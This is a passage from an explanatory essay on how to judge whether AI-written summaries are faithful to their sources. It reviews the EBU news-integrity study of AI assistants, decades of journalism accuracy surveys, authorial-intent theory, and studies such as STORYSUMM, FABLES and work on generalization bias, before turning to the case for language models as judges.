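The BBC then ran a larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to free versions of the four assistants in May and June 2025, and asked them to use its own reporting where possible. Some added questions about local news. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to the added ones. The organizers hid which assistant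 had produced each answer, but the journalists knew that all the answers came from AI.

These journalists worked for the broadcaster whose reporting the assistant was supposed to use, but a colleague may have written the article, and many answers drew on several articles or on other outlets. Most of the judges are therefore better described as outside experts than as source authors, though they know their employer's standards and care about its reputation.

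The journalists found at least one significant issue (one serious enough to have a material effect) in 45% of the answers to the shared questions. With minor issues included, the figure was 81%. The criteria also covered problems other than unfaithfulness, so neither figure is a rate of unfaithful summaries.

| What the journalists checked | Answers with a significant issue | Relation to faithfulness |
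|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | Includes claims that the cited source doesn't support, but also answers with no source at all |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | Includes answers that matched an outdated source |
| Context | 14% | Relevant when an omission changes the meaning of what remains |
| Direct quotes | 12% of the 1,053 answers with quotes | Directly relevant |
| Accuracy when citing the broadcaster's own content | 15% of the answers that did so | The closest to a rate of unfaithful answers |

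Copilot's answer to a BBC question about bird flu stated that a vaccine trial was underway in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The answer may have been faithful to the article, but it was almost 20 years out of date.

ChatGPT made a clearer faithfulness error when it answered a question from the Belgian broadcaster VRT. It wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events scientists analyzed in 2024. According to the source, scientists had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Climate change had therefore intensified 86% of the studied events, but ChatGPT's version implied 11%. Any reader who compared the two passages would agree that this was an error.

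Other objections required more editorial judgment. According to one answer, police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, but the BBC article showed that the new investigation began while his appeal was still underway. The BBC journalist considered this error unfair to the police and serious enough to prompt an editorial complaint. A reader outside journalism might have noticed the changed order of events without seeing why it mattered. In another case, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that its source had suggested he lacked "preparation". RTVE called the difference very relevant, but some careful readers would probably accept either word.

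The journalists' feedback suggested that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because the assistants' links were often unhelpful. The fiction writers, who already knew the only source, had needed just minutes, though their task was very different.

The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, because the EBU uses it to argue that AI companies should be more accountable and that publishers should have more control over their content. As a safeguard, a team at each broadcaster checked whether clear evidence supported every significant issue its journalists had marked. This check would have removed some unfair criticisms but would not have found errors in answers that a journalist had passed.

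The results also varied between newsrooms. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of the answers it rated, while the BBC found them in 37% of the 237 it rated. Both worked in English and asked the same 30 questions, although the BBC's figure also includes its additional questions. Because each newsroom rated only its own set of answers, it is hard to tell whether the assistants handled DW's reporting worse or DW's journalists were stricter.

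The BBC's figure had fallen from 51% in its first study. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance and probably reflects some real improvement. However, the organizers had to choose the questions further in advance the second time, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle less well. Significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size.

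### Follow-ups in 2026

The EBU does not appear to have published a newer round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cites the October 2025 figures. In that study, the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results are for models that are now well behind the best available.

Other organizations have tested newer chatbots, but without asking newsrooms to judge how their own articles were used. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or applied one UK nation's rules to the whole country. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*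 reported that researchers at Forum AI had asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. Both projects mainly tested whether answers were true, so neither updates the EBU's 15% figure for answers that misrepresented a broadcaster's own reporting.

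## The case against treating the author's word as final

An author has a stake in how a summary presents her work, so there is reason to doubt her judgment of the summary. Few people would let a restaurant owner decide whether a bad review was fair, even though the owner knows far more about the kitchen than the critic does.

Even an author with no stake may be the wrong person to have the final say. Suppose two physicians happened to write identical reports of a drug trial, but by "stopped" one meant that the trial was over and the other meant that it had paused. If their intentions decided what counts as faithful, the same summary would be faithful to one report and unfaithful to the other, and no reader could tell which without asking the physicians. People usually read a summary to learn what they would have learned from the original, which would have told them only that the trial stopped.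 On this view, an author can offer valuable evidence of what a text means but can't overrule the text.

Studies of AI summaries provide little evidence of how much authors' interests distort their verdicts, because the researchers rarely had anyone else check the authors' objections. Journalism researchers have a much longer record, having asked people in the news since the 1930s to find the mistakes in stories about themselves.

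### Mailing stories back to the people in them

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley, a newspaperman turned academic, tested the common complaint that newspapers are always wrong. He mailed 1,000 articles from three local Minnesota papers to people named in them and asked them to report any errors. Of the 591 articles he got back, 46% contained at least one error, according to the people who replied. They most often reported errors in meaning, followed by wrong names and titles. Porlezza (2019), in *Accuracy in Journalism*, traces about 80 years of research using Charnley's method, which researchers adopted partly because it is simple.

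A news source, meaning a person whom a reporter quotes or describes, is in a similar position to a source author. Both know what they meant, and both see a stranger's condensed version of it in public. The important difference is that a news source often wrote nothing down, so nobody can compare the story with an original. The two positions are most alike when a newspaper covers a scientist's published paper.

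The main surveys after Charnley's produced error rates between 41% and 61%. The largest, published by Scott Maier in 2005, had the highest rate. He sent out 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers and got 3,287 back. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) repeated the procedure in Europe in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*. For each article, they picked one main news source and sent that person a copy with a six-page questionnaire. It listed types of error to check off and asked how serious each one was, from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). They never surveyed the same person twice.

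Maier's respondents found factual errors in 48% of the American stories and subjective errors, meaning technically correct but misleading information, in 46.5%. Many stories had both, which is why the combined figure is only 61%. The respondents don't seem to have held grudges against the newspapers, since they gave the factual errors an average severity of 2.8 out of 7 and rated the newspapers' credibility at 5.1 out of 7. In Switzerland, news sources found factual errors in 60% of stories but rated them milder, at 2.5. Porlezza and his coauthors suggest that Swiss sources may have been less willing to overlook small mistakes.

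Personal relationships also affect the verdicts. William Blankenburg found in 1970 that news sources were less critical of a story if they knew the reporter. Authors have no personal relationship with a language model, so they may judge its summaries more strictly than a colleague's.

None of this shows whether the news sources were right. In a later study of more than 1,200 flawed stories, Maier assumed that their factual complaints were correct, according to Slate. The newspapers had corrected 23 of the stories. In Ireland, Fox and colleagues (2009) checked the facts in 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29, or 54%, which is in the same range as the rates from news sources. This small, independent check suggests that people in the news don't wildly exaggerate the number of mistakes, although they may not be marking the same mistakes that a fact checker would.

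### How the questions change the error rate

Surveys of scientists have produced very different results depending on how the researchers asked for a verdict.

| Study | What the scientists had to do | Stories they passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tankard and Ryan (1974) | Go through a long checklist of possible errors | 8.8% |
| Pulford (1976) | Go through a shorter checklist | 29.4% |
| Tichenor (1971) | Say whether the article was generally accurate | 94.5% |

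James Tankard and Michael Ryan used science stories from 20 newspapers, and Lynn Pulford used 166 stories from nine Texas dailies. Tichenor's *Science, Mass Media, and the Public* (1971) describes interviews with 73 scientists about locally written articles that quoted them. The studies differed in their newspapers and years as well as their questions, so the questions can't explain the whole gap, but they probably explain much of it.

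Part of the effect is arithmetic. If a story has a 10% chance of failing each item on a checklist, and the items are independent, 35% of stories would pass all the items on a ten-item list (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), but only 12% would pass a twenty-item list. In reality errors cluster in bad stories, so the pass rate would fall more slowly as the list grows. A checklist also reminds people of faults they would not have thought of. Similarly, the fiction writers in *Reading Subtext* flagged errors in summaries to which they had already given full marks.

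The content of the checklist matters as much as its length. The most common complaints in Tankard and Ryan's survey included missing information about methods (35.2%) and results (33.7%). A scientist may consider such an omission an inaccuracy, while a newspaper editor considers it normal practice. Carsten and Illman (2002), in *Perceptions of accuracy in science writing*, note that many comments in earlier surveys were about completeness or style, and that technical experts and writers often disagree about what accuracy is.

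The share of news stories judged faulty can depend heavily on whether omissions count as errors. In a Taiwanese study, *新聞媒體如何建構科學真實* (roughly, "How the news media construct scientific reality"), Chang (2013) had two trained coders compare 224 newspaper stories about health research with the original papers. The coders looked for four basic facts: who the research subjects were, and when, where and how the researchers collected the data. They found a mistake about at least one of these facts in 14% of the stories, but at least one was missing from 93%.

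Chang left questions of interpretation to the scientists. She mailed them the stories about their own work and got 127 usable replies. The scientists thought that 36% of the articles overgeneralized their findings and that 33% misstated facts. Chang warns that scientists may condemn news reports wholesale, and two scientists declined to rate stories because they knew the journalists. But the scientists gave somewhat lower overall ratings to stories that, according to the coders, left out the research method or the date of the data. The scientists never saw the coders' results, so their ratings reflected at least some faults that other people could confirm.

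Tichenor's research also bears on whether a summary serves its readers. Members of the public read the articles and then described what they remembered, and the scientists judged those descriptions. On average the scientists accepted 64.5% of the readers' statements about an article, although they had called nearly all the articles accurate. Some of the readers must have been careless, but the writing also mattered, since people understood articles better when the reporter had explained the scientific terms. An author who approves a summary is confirming that it matches what she knows, but she is in a poor position to predict what someone without her knowledge will take from it.

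### When the reporters answered back

In the summer of 1980, Tillinghast (1982, *Newspaper Errors*) spent four weeks in the newsroom shared by two California papers, the *San Jose Mercury* and the *San Jose News*. He mailed nearly all their bylined local stories to the news sources, who returned 270 of them, or 54%. The sources claimed 246 errors, with at least one in 47% of the stories. Tillinghast then took the complaints to the 47 reporters who had written the stories, a step most of these researchers had not taken.

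The reporters disputed 78% of the 200 claims about the text of their stories (editors were usually responsible for headlines). How often they accepted a claim depended on its subject and who was answering.

| Claims by type, or by the reporter who answered | Number of claims | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name | 84 | 46% |
| Subjective, such as an omission or distorted emphasis | 116 | 5% |
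| Reporter aged 35 or younger | 109 | 14% |
| Reporter aged 36 or older | 91 | 40% |
| Under 10 years in journalism | 89 | 16% |
| 10 years or more in journalism | 111 | 33% |
| Had worked for one or two newspapers | 59 | 47% |
| Had worked for three or more newspapers | 141 | 16% |

If an error counts only when both the news source and the reporter accept it, about 44 of the 200 claimed errors remain. These could have affected at most one story in six, compared with nearly half by the news sources' count. Tillinghast concludes that much of what people perceive as error "is instead a difference of opinion". To explain the disagreement in 44 disputed cases, about 60% of reporters said the source was too involved in events to see them clearly, and just under 40% said the source might have a pet project to promote.

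But reporters are interested parties too. Admitting a mistake is embarrassing, and a reporter can always call a complaint self-serving. Tillinghast did not think that news sources were simply mistaken, because then different groups of reporters should have disagreed with them at about the same rate. Instead, older reporters accepted many more of the complaints than younger ones, so he suspected that there were more errors than reporters "will, or can, admit." However, reporters who had worked for more newspapers accepted fewer complaints, which complicates the pattern. Tillinghast also did not check whether older and younger reporters had faced similar complaints, so some of the gap may come from the stories they had covered.

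"Difference of opinion" plausibly describes the subjective claims. Earlier researchers had interviewed both sides and found that an angle the reporter considered newsworthy could strike the news source as overemphasis, a disagreement that can't be settled by looking up a fact. The phrase is much less convincing for the objective claims. The spelling of a name or the number of people at a meeting has a right answer, yet the reporters rejected 54% of complaints about such facts, and the study doesn't establish who was wrong in each case.

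Researchers also disagree about which errors are factual and which are matters of judgment. Many counted misquotation as a factual error, but Tillinghast examined the complaints about quotes and concluded that most were matters of judgment. Misquotation was the most common factual error in Maier's American survey, affecting 21% of the stories. By Tillinghast's definition, fewer of those stories would have contained factual errors.

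Two other researchers, Kocher and Shaw, proposed getting around the problem by comparing each fact in a story with an official record. Porlezza objects that most facts in the news have no such record. But when a summary is based on a written document, the document records nearly everything the summary should contain, so a third person can settle many disputes between an author and a summarizer by looking up the passage. Tillinghast could not do this with a half-remembered interview. The newspaper surveys probably make authors' complaints look harder to resolve than they would be for written sources.

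### Two reasons for harsh verdicts

The complaints about AI summaries in the ACM's Digital Library led Nelson to ask why authors reacted so strongly. He proposes two explanations, one of which gives a reason to trust an author's verdict and the other a reason to doubt it.

Nelson thinks that text can produce something like the "uncanny valley", the hypothesis that people like artificial figures more as they become more human, until the figures are almost human and suddenly seem repellent. Authors tolerate mistakes from a program that extracts citations or assigns keywords, but they regard writing abstracts as their own job. Even if they could find no real errors in an AI summary, he suggests, they would fault its phrasing and structure because they knew that AI had written it. If he is right, some of their complaints are about who wrote the summary.

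His other explanation is the "Gell-Mann amnesia effect", the novelist Michael Crichton's term for what happens when readers notice how badly a newspaper covers a subject they know well, then trust its coverage of subjects they don't. By this account, authors are harshest about AI summaries of their own work because that is where they can see the flaws. Nelson gives an example from his own reading, when he looked up AI summaries of a biology preprint, far from his field, and found them easier to follow than the authors' abstract. When he asked himself whether they were good, he answered "I guess so", since he had nothing to judge them against. If this explanation is correct, the author's harshness is justified and outsiders are too lenient.

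Tichenor's scientists, however, were more favorable to the article that quoted them, which 94.5% approved of, than to science news in general, which only 58.9% considered accurate. Perhaps they were more lenient because they had met the reporter.

Nelson's remedy is for the library to offer several summaries, because different readers need different ones. A version for high school students, for example, would be expected to simplify. He points out that researchers write for their peers, and that writing for teenagers is a different skill. An author might well object to a sentence that is right for a sixteen-year-old.

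### Whether a writer's intention counts

Literary critics have argued for decades about how much authority a writer has over the meaning of her work. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. The poem itself, they said, shows what the poet intended if he succeeded. If he failed, a critic has to look for his intention outside the poem, and is then no longer discussing the poem.

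Wimsatt and Beardsley allowed critics some outside knowledge. A critic may use dictionaries and history and, with some care, consider what a word meant to the author and his circle, but she may not settle a question of interpretation by asking the author. Their example was a line about mermaids singing in T. S. Eliot's "Prufrock", which may allude to John Donne. Eliot was alive and someone could have written to him, but they thought his reply would have no bearing on the poem.

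E. D. Hirsch defended the author in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). He argued that the same words can usually support several readings, and that none is more correct than the others unless the author's own meaning has priority. He separated a text's meaning, which is what the author meant by the words and does not change, from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to a particular reader or time. A critic can find new significance in an old play without claiming that the playwright put it there. But Hirsch counted an intention as part of the meaning only if the words can convey it to someone else, a limit that people who cite him for the author's side sometimes forget.

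An invented story ends with a widow laying the table for two. The writer meant that her memory is failing and she has forgotten that her husband is dead, but a summary describes the second plate as a tribute to him. Wimsatt and Beardsley would have the judge check the summary against the story. If earlier scenes show the widow losing her keys and repeating herself, the summary has missed evidence that any careful reader could find. If there are no such scenes, the tribute is a fair reading, whatever the writer had in mind. For Hirsch, the summary is wrong as long as the ending can convey forgetfulness at all, even if most readers think of mourning first.

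The two positions differ only where the text allows both readings. Under either one, a summary need not capture an idea that the words could not convey, however important it was to the writer. Hirsch would probably side with the physician whose trial had paused, because "stopped" can mean "paused". But he would not expect a summary to mention the faulty batch of the drug, which the report never hinted at.

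Hirsch's theory doesn't make an author's verdict on a summary final either. It gives authority to what she meant when she wrote, and what she says about it months later is only evidence, though usually very good evidence. She may have forgotten, or come to prefer a reading she heard from someone else. Under either theory, the safest course for a summarizer is to report the two plates and present any explanation as a possibility, since the story can be summarized without stating one reading as fact.

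### What authors add to their own summaries

Authors can also be too lenient, because they don't always notice the difference between what they know and what they wrote. The BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied are old but striking evidence of this. Each article opened with a one-sentence summary, usually written by the same journalist. The dataset's creators removed that sentence and used it as the model answer for a summarization program to imitate.

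Maynez and colleagues had annotators compare 500 of these sentences with the articles they came from. The 2021 paper *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* reports that the annotators found information absent from the article in 73.1% of the journalists' sentences, and misused information from the article in 7.4%. The unsupported material included names in 35.9% of the sentences and numbers in 18.2%.

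News writers often put a person's full name or an exact figure in the opening sentence and don't repeat it, so removing that sentence also removed the support for that detail. A judge working only from the remaining text had to mark such details as unsupported, even when they were true. The journalist who wrote the article would probably have passed them all, because she knew the facts and had no reason to check whether the remaining text still contained them.

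Authors are quick to notice a false statement, but they may miss a true one that the text doesn't support, which is a weakness when they judge faithfulness. The distinction matters more for a model than for a journalist, because the journalists added details they knew, while the models were mostly guessing. Models trained on the journalists' sentences also learned to add details, and Maynez and colleagues found unfaithful material in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries the models wrote.

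## The case for careful outside readers

Authors catch many errors in AI summaries, but other readers might have caught most of them with enough time and care. Graduate students who checked a sample of the errors reported by fiction writers could confirm nearly all of them from the stories. A reader who can confirm an error from the text could usually have found it there. On this view, outside judges miss errors mainly because they read too fast or follow a poor annotation protocol, and researchers can fix both problems without tracking down the author.

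### The same 96 summaries, checked three ways

Much of the evidence for this view comes from STORYSUMM. Subbiah and colleagues took 32 amateur stories, most less than a page long, from two Reddit forums and had three language models summarize each one. Judges then decided whether each of the 96 summaries was faithful.

The results depended heavily on who judged the summaries. The researchers first had four crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, label every summary. They counted a summary as faithful if at least three of the four workers in a group passed it. The Mechanical Turk workers found 97% of the summaries faithful, and the Upwork workers found 64%. The researchers report that they themselves found 45% faithful, but their detailed results imply that 45% (43 of the 96) were unfaithful and 55% were faithful. Either way, they were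 stricter than both groups of crowdworkers.

They then stopped using Mechanical Turk and compared three annotation protocols:

- **Sentence by sentence.** Three Upwork workers labeled each sentence and gave a written reason whenever they marked one unfaithful. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence. Each worker earned $100 for the whole set.
- **Discussing experts.** Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on one label.
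- **Suggested errors.** GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies between the story and the summary. Three new Upwork workers wrote whether they agreed with each suggestion, then labeled the summary.

Finally, the researchers merged the results. They included every summary marked unfaithful under the first two protocols, but reviewed the errors reported under the third and removed the false alarms. The merged set contains 60 unfaithful summaries.

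| Protocol | Summaries marked unfaithful | Of these, unfaithful in the merged set | Share of the 60 found | Found by no other protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 58% | 2 |
| Discussing experts | 43 | 43 | 72% | 4 |
| Suggested errors | 65 | 50 | 83% | 6 |

Each protocol caught errors that the other two missed. Only the sentence-by-sentence workers noticed that a summary used a mix of pronouns for a male narrator. Only the experts noticed that a terrier wasn't named Tomorrow, but mistakes the word for his name when a girl tells him she will see him tomorrow. Only the workers with GPT-4's suggestions caught a summary in which a man rejects a woman and calls her a Karen, when in the story his husband calls her that. A reader can recognize any of these mistakes without the writer's help.

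GPT-4's suggestions also misled people. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father, using the narrator, Hope, as the vessel. One summary described Hope as a victim of the curse. GPT-4 suggested that this was an error, and the workers agreed, although Hope says that the woman cursed her to this life. About 15 of the 65 summaries that this protocol marked unfaithful turned out to be faithful.

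A later protocol, from Ding and colleagues, reverses the order. Trained annotators first labeled each sentence, giving evidence from the source if they called it unfaithful. Five language models then labeled the same sentences, and the annotators revisited any label that differed from at least one model's. People who have already committed to an answer may be harder to persuade that a faithful sentence contains an error, though the design doesn't test this.

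The overlap between the STORYSUMM protocols suggests that experts may not be essential. Together, the two groups of Upwork workers found 56 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, more than the experts found on their own. But someone still had to rule out the false alarms, and in this study the experts did that.

### Judges who agree and are still wrong

The sentence-by-sentence workers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They found only 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, even though most researchers would treat labels this consistent as the truth. Kappa is just as high when everyone misses the same error as when everyone catches it. The voting rule also hid some disagreement, because it discarded any error that only one of the three workers noticed.

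The experts looked much less reliable. Before their discussion, all three gave the same label to only 46% of the summaries, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin. This was partly because they judged whole summaries of about six sentences, so a disagreement over one sentence could split the verdict. But their disagreements were useful, since each one led them to discuss a summary that somebody had misjudged. They still missed 17 of the 60.

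The experts' record also looks better than it should, because the same researchers decided what went into the merged set. They accepted all of their own findings, so none could count as false alarms. The merged set also leaves out any errors that all three protocols missed. STORYSUMM shows that outsiders can find errors other outsiders miss, but not how much the Reddit writers would have added, because nobody asked them to check the summaries.

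### The Valentine's Day story

One STORYSUMM story opens like a romance. The narrator longs for a valentine, a woman says yes, and he declares, "Her heart was mine." He later stabs her, taking care not to damage her heart, and cuts it out to eat. According to one summary, the story follows someone who "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". Workers who checked the summary sentence by sentence did not flag this description.

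Someone who checks the summary's first sentence against the first part of the story will find plenty of support for it. Only the ending reveals that he was luring her to her death and meant the line about her heart literally, so the judge has to reconsider a sentence that had seemed fine. Checking one sentence at a time is good for catching a wrong number or name, but it may make this sort of error harder to notice, because the evidence against the sentence is far from the passage that the sentence seems to describe.

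"Dreams of finding love" is an odd description of a man planning a murder. The summary could be defended as preserving the writer's trick of misleading readers at first, but only if it later corrects the impression.

Another summary, apparently of the same story, wrongly describes the narrator as preparing a meal for the woman. In the story, the meal is only for him. She is puzzled to see a single plate, and her heart ends up on it.

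The writer would probably have spotted both errors immediately, having built the story around the double meaning. But the text contains everything a stranger needs to spot them too.

### Automatic checkers in 2024

Subbiah and colleagues also tested automatic checkers, all using models from 2024 or earlier. They scored the checkers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries that a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches. A checker that passes every summary gets 50%, even if nearly all of them are faithful.

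No checker scored above 70%. When asked directly whether each summary was faithful, Claude 3 answered yes for 95% of them and scored 54%. The best method overall split each summary into separate claims and used GPT-4 to check them one by one. It scored 65% and caught 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, as many as the sentence-by-sentence workers, but it also wrongly flagged about ten faithful ones.

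The researchers also scored this GPT-4 method against only the labels from the sentence-by-sentence workers. It got 67% and the experts got 69%, so a developer who had only those labels might have concluded that GPT-4 was as good as an expert. Against the merged set, the experts scored 86%, though part of their lead comes from how the researchers built that set. These results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the problem with the labels would affect tests of any model.

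Newer models may also make subtler errors. The sentence-by-sentence workers marked 15 summaries by older models as unfaithful, and in 9 of them all three workers caught the same error. For newer models, all three did so in 5 of 20. However, the two groups of models summarized different stories, and these counts are small.

### How good are crowdworkers?

The 97% figure suggests that Mechanical Turk workers are far too lenient, and Subbiah and colleagues advise against using the platform to check faithfulness. Crowdworkers can also be too harsh.

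Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, hired 124 people through Prolific to check short AI-written hotel highlights against the descriptions they came from. The researchers took sensible precautions, running three pilot studies, hiring only native English speakers with good approval ratings, and paying a bonus to workers who passed two attention checks. One check was a highlight that listed Hudson River views for a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed.

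Experts from the company then reviewed 60 passages that workers had marked as errors and found nothing wrong with 32. The problem was worse for longer hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that when workers couldn't quickly find a detail in the description, they marked it as unsupported. After spending almost £800, the researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with potentially subjective judgments.

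Two studies from November 2026 reexamined the ratings that Fabbri and colleagues had collected from five crowdworkers and three experts. The crowdworkers' average scores were almost unrelated to the experts'. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows that carelessness among the crowdworkers alone can't explain this, because careless ratings would be random and these were consistent. One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

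The crowdworkers seem to have been responding to something other than the quality of the summaries. The choice of model, out of 16, explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the criterion. It explained about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would produce, while the choice of article explained 11% to 16%. Perhaps the crowdworkers gave higher marks to summaries of articles they found clear or interesting, but Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The experts also had a second round of scoring, so the two groups differed in procedure as well as skill, as Narayanan warns.

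Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, measured agreement between experts and crowdworkers on faithfulness, which these ratings call consistency. They got −0.35, where a negative number means systematic disagreement. A difference in how the two groups scored could be enough to push the figure below zero. The experts gave most summaries very high marks for consistency, while the crowdworkers spread their scores more evenly and gave a 4 out of 5 most often. The crowdworkers probably didn't prefer unfaithful summaries, since Narayanan found almost no correlation on this quality.

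Direct comparisons of this kind are rare. Narayanan examined 13 collections that researchers use to test LLM judges and found that few release separate ratings of the same items by two groups of people. The summaries in this comparison came from systems that are now very old, but that matters less when the question is how people rate summaries.

These results also bear on a newer study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people's summaries were more faithful than those of 2026 models. The study relied on crowdworkers and used an agreement level of at least 0.7 as a quality check, but agreement doesn't show that the workers were judging faithfulness. The language models used as separate judges also rated people's summaries as more faithful, which gives the finding some support.

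Crowdworkers vary widely. Subbiah and colleagues used crowdworkers from Upwork, who found many real errors after a trial exercise. The workers' combined pay was about $3 per summary, for stories that took only a few minutes to read.

### Readers who had already finished the book

Few people will read a novel just to check a summary of it, so for *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people on Upwork to check summaries of books they had already read for pleasure. The team bought copies of 26 books that these readers listed, almost all novels and most published in 2023 or 2024.

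Five models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. Checking claims is finer-grained than checking sentences, as STORYSUMM did. Zhang and colleagues found that people sometimes accept a sentence when only part of it is supported, much as they accept a whole summary that is mostly right. The FABLES readers, who had a searchable copy of the text, labeled each claim, gave a reason, and quoted evidence from the book where they could.

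| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 7% | 2% | under 1% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 17% | 11% | 3% |

These figures look much better than the fiction writers' verdicts in *Reading Subtext*, but they rate individual claims rather than whole summaries. A typical FABLES summary contained more than 20 claims, and under the strict rule one unfaithful claim makes the whole summary unfaithful. No more than five of the 130 summaries were faithful by that rule, and none of those came from Claude 3 Opus, the model with the highest share of accurate claims.

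Readers' reasons for rejecting claims support the case for outsiders. Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 unfaithful claims and found that the book directly contradicted 37% of them. For another 50%, readers inferred the error from indirect evidence. Only 7% of the rejections were subjective, such as a reader's view that a character made no real effort to face his past. About 6% relied on outside information, such as knowing that a novel was the second in its series. These readers could not have reported an error that only the novelist would recognize, so the breakdown can't show how common such errors are.

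Having read the whole book gave the readers some of an author's advantage. One could tell right away whether an abstract claim was true, but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it. The readers' quotations were also not much use to a judge who hadn't read the book. GPT-4 Turbo was worse at identifying unfaithful claims with only the quotations than with the full text. Even with the full text, the best automatic checker, Claude 3 Opus, was unreliable at catching them.

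Each book had one reader, the same weakness as in *Reading Subtext*, but here the researchers could partly check the readers' judgments by finding second readers for two books. The second readers gave the same label as the first to 91% of 115 claims. The kappa was lower, at 0.62, because most claims are faithful and two judges would often agree by chance. Finding a second reader for a popular novel is difficult and expensive, but it allows a check that is impossible when the judge is a book's only author.

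A reader spent about 11 hours on a book's five summaries and earned $200, so the 130 summaries cost $5,200, or $40 each. The fiction writers had cost about $17 per summary, but for much shorter texts. In Lozano, Ihara and colleagues' *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten physicians took more than 120 hours to make 200 assessments of medical summaries, or over half an hour each.

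### A fixed rule for scientific claims

Evaluators can also avoid depending on a judge's memory or opinion by checking for one kind of distortion with a rule written in advance. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) did this for claims broader than the research behind them. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They didn't consult the papers' authors.

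Their rule classifies a text as "generalized" if it states a result in any of three ways:

- as a general truth with no quantity attached ("parental warmth is protective")
- in the present tense, when a past-tense claim would cover only the people studied
- as a recommendation to do something

A summary overgeneralizes if it meets the rule and the original does not. For instance, one paper reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments. A model's summary said that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

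Two coders applied the rule. A third, who didn't know which texts AI had written, coded 100 texts separately and agreed closely with the others (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). The rule also made it practical to check thousands of summaries.

The odds that a model's summary contained a generalized claim were twice those for the original abstract. In summaries of 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o introduced a broader claim in 48, Llama 3.3 in 71 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14. Most models overgeneralized more when told to avoid inaccuracies. ChatGPT-4o's count rose to 61, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 8. Peters and Chin-Yee found more overgeneralization in most of the newer models they tested than in the older ones, but even the newest dated from early 2025.

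One objection is that a summary is supposed to generalize. People read about a drug trial to learn whether the drug works, and the exact sample may not matter to them. Scientists generalize too, and 54% of the original abstracts already met the rule. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that broad claims can be justified and useful, and they did not assess whether the evidence supported each one. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the paper's own claims, since its authors may have had reasons to be cautious.

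Their data also support a better answer, that it is possible to summarize a trial without broadening its conclusions, at least for readers who are experts themselves. For the 100 full articles, they found summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized claims. The odds of such claims were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

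The objection is still reasonable in individual cases. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in preventing further heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" for patients with established cardiovascular disease. Under the rule, this counts as a shift from description to recommendation, but many of the paper's authors would probably not object to it.

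A rule can sometimes make up for missing expertise. In the invented drug trial, a statistician would object to the sentence "The drug has no effect on pain." A coder who knows no statistics could flag it too, because the report gave the result in the past tense and only for the two groups studied. The same coder would have no reason to flag the false sentence "Eighty patients took the drug," because it is in the past tense and gives a number.

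## The case for AI models as judges

A language model can check for any error described in its prompt, whereas a fixed rule catches only the kind of distortion it was written to detect. The model also processes the whole source each time instead of relying on memory, and it costs very little. Schmidtová and colleagues spent almost £800 on crowdworkers to check hotel highlights, but less than $100 to run three language models two or three times each on about 500 of the same highlights. Two of the models passed the attention test that 76% of the crowdworkers failed.

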